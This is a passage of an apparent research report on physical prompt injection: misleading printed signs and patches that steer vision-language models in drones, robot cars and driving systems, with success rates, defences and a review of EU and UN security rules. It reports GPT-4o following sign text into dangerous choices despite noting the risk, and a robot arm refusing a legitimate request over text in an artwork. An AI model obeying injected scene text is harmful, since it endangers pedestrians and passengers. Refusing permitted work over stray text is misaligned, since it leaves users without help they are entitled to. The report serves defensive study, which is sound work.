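The paper's introduction gives best success rates of 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for DriveLM, 72.8% for landing and at least 87% for the real car. The revised paper's detailed results for tracking are lower, at about 92%. The first three rows below are for pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs, and "no attack" is how often the model made the attacker's preferred choice anyway:

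| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on another vehicle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign nearby | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

In DriveLM, the sign raised the rate of dangerous choices by 80 percentage points with GPT-4o but only 18 with InternVL, which often made the dangerous choice even without the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they're right, improving a model's reading could also make it easier to attack.

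These percentages rest on limited evidence. The data sets contain just over a hundred images in total, or possibly somewhat more, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials behind each result. Nearly all the figures measure model-level success, meaning they count the model's answers to single pictures. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports "81.8% success on driverless cars", but the DriveLM test used photographs and involved no moving car. The researchers didn't test any production cars or robotaxis.

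One test, run in a flight simulator, followed a drone's decision through to the landing. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When a sign was placed on the other roof, which was strewn with debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height, its angle and the light varied.

Perhaps most worrying, GPT-4o detected the danger in two cases and still chose to move. In its written reasons with the robot car, it noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. In a DriveLM scene with people crossing, it chose to turn left and gave the traffic signal as its reason. A false sign also overrode a genuine stop sign in the same picture. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English worked too, which could help an attacker avoid notice.

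### Comparison with SceneTAP

*SceneTAP* (2024) presents an earlier method, in which a vision-language model chooses misleading text and a natural-looking place for it in a given picture. The method was moderately successful at its original task of making models answer questions about pictures wrongly. It raised the average error rate of three open models from 26% to 57%, and GPT-4o's error rate reached 34%.

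Burbano and colleagues adapted SceneTAP to drone landing, where it succeeded 6% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 68% for their own method on the same pictures. The comparison favours their newer method because it can try many signs and adjust after failures, while SceneTAP has only one attempt at its text. But a real attacker with access to the model could also keep trying.

SceneTAP also assumes that the attacker knows exactly which picture the camera will take. Burbano and colleagues tested the value of that knowledge by designing a separate sign for each landing picture. These signs succeeded 84% of the time on the pictures they were designed for, compared with 68% for the general sign. On new pictures, they succeeded only 48% of the time, compared with 71% for the general sign. The general sign is the more realistic threat to a moving vehicle.

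The researchers also tried a patch with no readable meaning on another open model, LLaVA. It worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and reached 40% only when it covered 64%. A patch that large would be hard to place on a roof and impossible to hide.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the full set of vehicle and drone tests on the leading models of late 2026. Chang and colleagues came closest when they reproduced the landing attack on Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. The sign led the model to choose a roof with people on it.

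In a wider comparison, they put plain white text in the corner of pictures and showed the pictures to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but it followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. It could read the text but mostly left it out of its plans. Ignoring text in this way protects a vehicle from false signs, but it also means the vehicle can miss a warning about a real hazard. A robot arm running GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and also refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork.

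Plain text is also a weak attack. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes a method that adapts the injected text to the target model, and reports success rates of 47% against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These weren't vehicle tests, but they suggest that newer models are still vulnerable. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulated buildings and cities, even though the attacker didn't know what the user had asked, so keeping the prompt secret may not protect a system for long.

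### Whether the language part can move the vehicle

Several companies now use vision-language models in driving systems, but the amount of control the models have varies. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained using Google's Gemini that works beside a faster system combining camera, lidar and radar. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. The model and the faster system both feed a third component that generates the car's path, so the model influences the car's motion without steering it directly.

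Mobileye's model guides the planner but doesn't control the vehicle or output a path. PlusAI (2025) describes a model that suggests a move, such as slowing down or changing lanes, while a separate fast model handles the driving from moment to moment. Kodiak's *LLMs Take the Wheel* reports that the company has integrated vision-language models into its driving system.

Nvidia's Alpamayo is different because the same model reasons in words and produces the path. According to Electronic Design's *Vision-Language-Action Model Opens Level 4 Frontier for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Nvidia released it as open-source software for route planning and real-time driving decisions. *ReasonBreak* (2026) shows that altering the typed navigation commands given to a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, can change both its reasoning and its path. Two attacks on its reasoning succeeded 38% and 43% of the time. A printed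 sign can't alter typed commands, but the result shows that text can affect where this model would drive.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gave four general-purpose models direct command of a Toyota Corolla's steering and speed on a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, and none of the others got past 45% of the course. There was a safety driver, the models could drive at no more than 3.5 metres a second, and the researchers did not test them with misleading signs.

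The commercial descriptions come from the companies themselves, and the word "advice" leaves unclear how much the language model influences the driving. If a planner accepts 99% of the model's suggestions, an attacker who can control those suggestions with a sign has almost complete control of the truck.

### Filtering the text or judging it

The crudest defence removes text from the picture before the model makes a decision. Chang and colleagues tested a filter that treated every embedded instruction as an attack, and it blocked all the helpful instructions along with all the misleading ones. A car with this filter would ignore a sign for a real road closure as well as one for a false detour.

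*Repeat-After-Me* tested blurring the text, through heavy compression or by halving the resolution, and extracting the text separately so that the model could examine it. None of these defenses brought the attack's success rate near zero on all three models, even though the attacker hadn't adapted to them.

Chang and colleagues propose having the model judge the text instead. In three separate calls, the model lists all the text and symbols in the scene, compares them with the user's request to label them helpful or misleading, and plans the action. In image-editing tests with GPT-4o, misleading text succeeded less than 6% of the time, while the system still followed at least 80% of the helpful text. On edited street photographs, the system ignored an advertisement with an arrow and stopped for a "Road Closed" sign.

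The design has two weak points. Once the judge labels a sign helpful, the planner ignores the user's request and follows only the sign, so an attacker who fools the judge gets a great deal of control. The three calls also take time. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026), a compressed driving model answered in about half a second. At that speed, three calls would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car doing 50 km/h travels about 21 metres.

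Better separation between instructions and what the camera sees would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a sign can mislead a model without giving it an order. The landing sign made a false claim about the roof, and GPT-4o treated the robot-car sign as evidence that the way was safe.

### Checking the action before the vehicle moves

A check on the proposed action can work without judging whether a sign is genuine. If the model proposes "proceed" and a separate detector has found a person in the car's path, the controller blocks the action. This check would have stopped the most dangerous DriveLM decisions. The detector should use different sensors from the model, for the same reason that an emergency brake needs its own sensors.

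Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate. The layer itself uses AI, so its independence depends on what it shares with the system it checks.

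The check has to examine the path, not the model's explanation of it. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes attacks on Alpamayo that aim to change its action without changing its written text. A monitor that checks only the text could approve a dangerous path because the explanation is sensible. The model's refusals are no substitute for a check either. GPT-6 Astra at first refused to drive Ramabadran and colleagues' car around an empty car park, but they cite a test in which it refused only two of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm.

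Another option is to let the language model add caution but never remove it. If the ordinary planner and the language model each propose a speed, the vehicle uses the lower one:

$$v = \min(v_{\text{planner}},\, v_{\text{language}})$$

If people are crossing and the planner proposes 0 km/h, the car stays still even if a false sign makes the language model propose 30 km/h. However, a false sign can still stop the car when the road is clear and the planner proposes 50 km/h. Runwal and colleagues propose a similar role for their model, which checks the scene once or twice a second and triggers a safe handover when it detects a problem.

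These two protections stop different things:

| What the sign causes | Collision check with its own sensors | Language model can only lower the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on while people cross | Blocks it | Blocks it if the planner has detected them |
| Landing on a crowded roof | Blocks it if the sensors can detect people from the air | Doesn't apply to the choice of roof |
| Following the wrong car | No effect | No effect |
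| Taking a false detour | No effect if the road is clear | No effect if the model can also choose the route |
| Stopping for no reason | No effect | No effect |

The attacks in the last three rows involve no collision, so a safety rule may not block them. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking. It also cites research on attackers who keep a robot stopped with false but plausible warnings. A delivery robot stuck on a pavement is a nuisance, but a lorry that stops on a motorway can kill someone. Preventing these attacks also requires comparing the action with the mission, for example by checking why a search drone has switched to a car that was nowhere near the last sighting.

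### Signs that a vehicle has to obey

The "only add caution" rule can leave a truck stuck when it needs to depart from normal traffic rules. PlusAI gives the example of a construction worker who waves traffic into a lane normally reserved for oncoming vehicles. An ordinary planner would not enter that lane, and the truck needs the language model because it can make an exception. If the model can only slow the truck down, the truck waits at the roadworks until somebody intervenes.

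Temporary signs raise the same difficulty. Burbano and colleagues point out that agents have to read signs, that some signs move, and that it is unclear how a vehicle should tell which ones are legitimate. Their future work includes ways to authenticate written instructions. A road authority could publish each detour in a digitally signed list, and vehicles could check signs against it. That should work for planned roadworks, but not for an emergency such as a burst water main, where a police officer may hold up a handwritten sign before the list is updated.

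People follow false detour signs too, so expecting a vehicle never to be fooled is probably too strict. But a driver who follows one still brakes for a pedestrian. A vehicle could similarly change its route because of an unconfirmed sign, but never ignore a person or an obstacle because of one. It could also accept that a road is closed but choose another way from its own map instead of following the sign's directions. A prankster could then delay the vehicle but not choose where it goes.

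This doesn't cover the worker waving traffic into the oncoming lane, because no stored map contains that route. The vehicle could stop and ask a human operator, or follow the worker's directions at walking pace with the collision check still active. Asking is safer if the operator can see the scene and answers quickly, but a fleet that asks at every set of roadworks will need many operators.

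## Security rules for home devices, factories and cars

Makers can choose whether to include most of the protections in the earlier cases, such as a collision check with its own sensors. Laws and standards remove some of that choice, but they were written mostly to prevent break-ins that use stolen passwords, unpatched software or forged messages. Putting a sticker in front of a camera doesn't require a break-in.

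The table gives the status of each set of rules in December 2026. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but following one is often the easiest way to show that a product complies with the law.

| Rules | Status | Who must follow them | Do they cover a misled model? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet in application | Providers of "high-risk" AI | Yes, by name | Technical file, test results, declaration of conformity |
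| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; reporting duties since September 11, 2026, most others from December 11, 2027 | Mainly makers of connected products | Not by name | Risk assessment, technical file, declaration of conformity |
| ETSI EN 303 645 (home devices) | Voluntary | Makers who adopt it | No | Completed checklist or laboratory test |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from January 20, 2027 | Mainly makers of machines | Partly; AI requirements due by August 2, 2028 | Risk assessment and technical file, sometimes an outside assessment |
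| IEC 62443 (industrial control systems) | Voluntary | Plant owners and suppliers who adopt it | No | Audit or certificate, if a customer wants one |
| CISA and partners' principles | Voluntary advice | Nobody | Yes | None |
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicles) | Law in the EU and other places that apply it | Vehicle makers | Partly, as sensor manipulation | Certificate, risk assessment, tests on a vehicle |
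| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Voluntary | Carmakers and suppliers who adopt it | Only through its general risk analysis | Documents and audits |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI safety in vehicles) | Voluntary | Carmakers and suppliers who adopt it | Yes, mainly as a safety problem | A documented safety argument |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 is the only binding text in the table that names attacks on models. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", along with poisoning and confidentiality attacks. Confidentiality attacks presumably include model inversion, and perhaps extraction.

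The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, including those caused by a system's surroundings, so it would apply to a camera blinded by low sun. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who deliberately exploit a weakness, for example with a sticker meant to fool the camera. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to build in resistance to both, but the article doesn't say how much is enough. It requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" and tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard these provisions are to put into practice in light of machine-learning research, and aims to help the people writing the standards and benchmarks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests what evidence a company might keep, including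 reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions.

The article covers only high-risk systems and has not taken effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The article will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems and safety components in the water supply. It will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than before, to AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

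The same amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether many systems are high-risk. Its introduction excludes AI meant only for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety. That probably excludes many of the factory inspection models and maintenance forecasts described earlier. A smart-home assistant also seems to fall under the convenience exclusion, although the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. Even if the AI in a home device met the definition, Article 15 would apply through the safety laws only if those laws required an outside body to assess the device, and most home devices don't need that.

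The water-plant detector is harder to classify. An earlier part of the AI Act's introduction gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A detector for both burst pipes and intruders might therefore be high-risk, while one sold only to detect intruders would not be.

Article 15 of the AI Act mostly does not apply directly to type-approved cars, which are models that an authority must approve before the maker can sell them. The Act lists vehicle laws in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of its provisions apply to products covered by that section. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. That duty has applied since July 27, 2026, but it sets no deadline for a rule about adversarial examples.

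The amendment also moved machinery to Section B, but it requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15. These must apply by August 2, 2028. The Commission has no equivalent obligation for cars. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the change as a move to sector-specific rules. The law that machine makers already use should therefore end up requiring roughly the protection Article 15 describes.

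### Home devices

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including nearly every smart speaker and home camera. Springlex's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024), an unofficial copy of part of the law, says products must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity "based on the risks". Makers must also test security regularly and provide free security updates. Makers of most products can assess for themselves whether they comply. Security cameras, smart locks and home voice assistants are classed as "important" products, which need an outside assessment unless the maker follows recognised standards.

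Those requirements don't mention adversarial examples, so a maker that considers them unlikely could write a risk assessment that covers passwords and updates but not the model. A maker whose product is also high-risk AI has less freedom. According to Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, but only if the maker's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

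The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, and Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says it includes products that were already on the market. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report. These periods start when the maker, after a prompt first assessment, is reasonably certain of the exploitation or incident.

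A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that somebody has used it maliciously. If researchers attacked their own speakers, as Nassi and colleagues did, the maker would still have to deal with the flaw but wouldn't have to report it to the authorities within a day.

ETSI, a European standards body, wrote EN 303 645 as a voluntary baseline for consumer devices. Makers who follow it do not use shared default passwords, and they accept vulnerability reports, keep software updated and protect personal data. Britain made three of these measures compulsory in 2024. Under the standard, devices should also validate input from user interfaces, other programs and networks, but a photograph of someone wearing a jacket designed to fool an AI model is still valid data. ETSI has since published separate security requirements for AI models, which are also voluntary.

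### Factories

Machinery law focuses on preventing injuries rather than break-ins, which makes it useful against attacks on AI models. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), requires control systems to withstand foreseeable outside influences, including malicious attempts that could create a hazard. It also requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is less clear whether this includes models that stop learning once the maker has installed them, as those in most inspection and safety cameras do.

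IEC 62443 is a family of standards for protecting industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, sets a security level for each, and gives separate duties to owners, installers and suppliers. This would make it harder for an intruder to falsify readings in a water plant. One part also requires the system to check its inputs and to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. Both requirements help against a crude attack but do little against a false reading that looks plausible.

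The voluntary advice is much more specific. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, is for operators of power stations, water plants and other critical infrastructure. It recommends adding adversarial inputs to the list of threats, hiring people to test the system by attacking it, and training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and what they see and hear themselves. It also advises operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

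One of their examples, a fictional plan for forecasting generator failures, is less thorough. The only risk they list is replacing equipment too early, but a falsely optimistic forecast, like the one for the factory press, can be much worse.

CISA and its partners also point out that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial plants. They advise operators to fill some of the gap with contracts that require suppliers to disclose what AI a product contains, warn customers if they find signs that the AI may give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. A large utility can probably insist on these terms, but a small factory buying one camera probably can't.

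### Cars

According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, every new vehicle in the EU has had to meet UN Regulation 155 since July 7, 2024. Great Britain followed on June 1, 2026, but only for new vehicle types. The United States doesn't apply it.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to have a certificate for its security management, which lasts up to three years, and to do an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type. The carmaker must also test its protections before approval. The authority then checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the carmaker rated as high. After approval, the carmaker must keep watching for attacks, deal with them "within a reasonable timeframe" and report at least once a year. An authority can withdraw the approval if the carmaker fails to comply.

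The regulation never mentions AI. The closest threat it lists is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. An adversarial patch on a truck seems to belong in the same category, because it is also a physical input that involves no software breach. However, the listed mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which such a patch doesn't require.

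The UNECE regulation is more helpful where it requires carmakers to find another suitable protection if the listed one isn't enough, and where it suggests comparing different sources of information to guard against falsified driving data. An emergency brake with its own radar relies on the same principle. A conscientious carmaker could therefore use the regulation to justify serious tests against printed patches, but one that wanted to avoid them could argue that a printed pattern isn't a cyber threat, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components".

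ISO/SAE 21434, also the basis for the Gemini researchers' risk scores, is the usual way to organise this work. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes a close match between the standard and the regulation. The standard's risk analysis can include an adversarial patch, but only if someone on the team thinks of it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is more directly about models. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by an AI component's shortcomings and calls for a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An adversarial patch doesn't fit neatly under either document, because it is a security problem that exploits a safety weakness.

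The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The Act may well cover driver-assistance devices that owners buy separately and install themselves.

### One jacket in three places

Suppose somebody prints a pattern on a jacket that hides the wearer from a popular person detector, even though nobody has altered the detector's software. A burglar could wear the jacket past a home alarm camera. A worker who doesn't know what the pattern does could walk into the area around a robot arm that should stop when its camera detects a person. A pedestrian could wear it across a road.

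This is probably how the duties would fall once all the laws in the table apply:

| | Home alarm camera | Robot arm | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test for it? | The maker, if its risk assessment includes such patterns | The maker, as part of showing that the machine is safe | The carmaker, if it treats the pattern as a relevant risk |
| Who must report it? | The maker, within 24 hours of learning that a burglar has used it | The maker, if it causes serious harm or somebody exploits it deliberately | The carmaker, in its regular report |
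| Who must fix it? | The maker, during the product's support period | The maker; the employer must keep workers safe in the meantime | The carmaker, within a reasonable time |

The robot's maker has the least room to argue, because a moving arm is an obvious hazard to anyone near it, whether or not the jacket was meant as sabotage. The maker can also solve the problem without improving the model, for example with a light curtain that cuts the arm's power when anything crosses the beam.

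If the maker of the camera or the car leaves printed patterns out of the risk assessment it writes, the product may never be tested against them. For the car, the vehicle authority reviews the assessment before sale and can refuse approval if the carmaker has ignored a listed threat. But the authority's tests verify the protections the carmaker has documented, so they may not reveal a missing one.

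Reporting of attacks would also be incomplete. A burglary victim whose alarm stayed silent might blame a flat battery. The camera's maker can't report an exploit it doesn't know about, and to discover one it would need to keep the relevant images or get them from the owner. Carmakers must provide data that helps investigators analyse attempted attacks, but a log that records only "no person detected" would look the same whether an attack hid a person or the road was empty.

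A fix is also less certain to last than one for ordinary software. A programmer can fix a flaw in a login page and check that it is gone, but retraining the detector on pictures of the jacket may only lead the attacker to design another one. A door sensor, a light curtain or a second kind of sensor in the car would be a better fix, but a software update can't add hardware to products people already own.

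### Costs, long lives and tests that date quickly

Makers complain about the cost of complying with these rules, and regulators have partly agreed. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because the compliance burden was heavier than it had expected and costs could rise significantly. Its Cyber Resilience Act also exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

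The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had warned that routine security fixes might trigger disproportionate compliance work. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, it welcomes changes the Commission made in July 2026 to reduce that risk and give makers more flexibility over product support. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, but in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects the authorities to use it when they interpret the law.

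The delay also gives makers more time to launch products that can avoid the new requirements. Under the amended AI Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type without meeting those requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A product launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years with no Article 15 duties. Its maker might hesitate to replace a weak model with a stronger one, because the replacement could count as a significant change and trigger the full rules.

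Long product lives make security duties harder to meet. A factory machine may run for 30 years, and a chip chosen today may be unable to run the defences needed in 2040. The Cyber Resilience Act limits the duty to a support period, normally at least five years, while Regulation 155 requires a carmaker's security management to cover a vehicle type until the last one is off the road. The second rule protects owners better, but nobody knows what it will cost to defend a 20-year-old AI model that processes a car's camera images. For plants, CISA and its partners offer a cheaper option, which is to make sure that the operator can turn the AI off and carry on without it.

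The objection about tests is the strongest of the three. Attackers search for a pattern that works, and they can start after the maker has published its test. A test in which 300 patterns all fail to fool a detector would be reassuring if attackers picked their patterns at random from the same collection, as with hand sampling in a factory. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers defeated 13 published defences, which suggests that a certificate based on a fixed set of attacks could be out of date within months.

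Regulators mostly require a process instead of a particular test. Carmakers must keep their risk assessments current and confirm every year that their protections still work, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. This keeps outdated tests out of the law, but it also makes it easier to comply through paperwork alone. A regulator could ask for two things that would go out of date more slowly: an attack by independent testers who know the current methods, and a test of what the whole product does when the model is assumed to be wrong. The second needs no adversarial pattern. Testers can feed the car a false distance, as Chen and colleagues did in their simulator, and see whether it still brakes.
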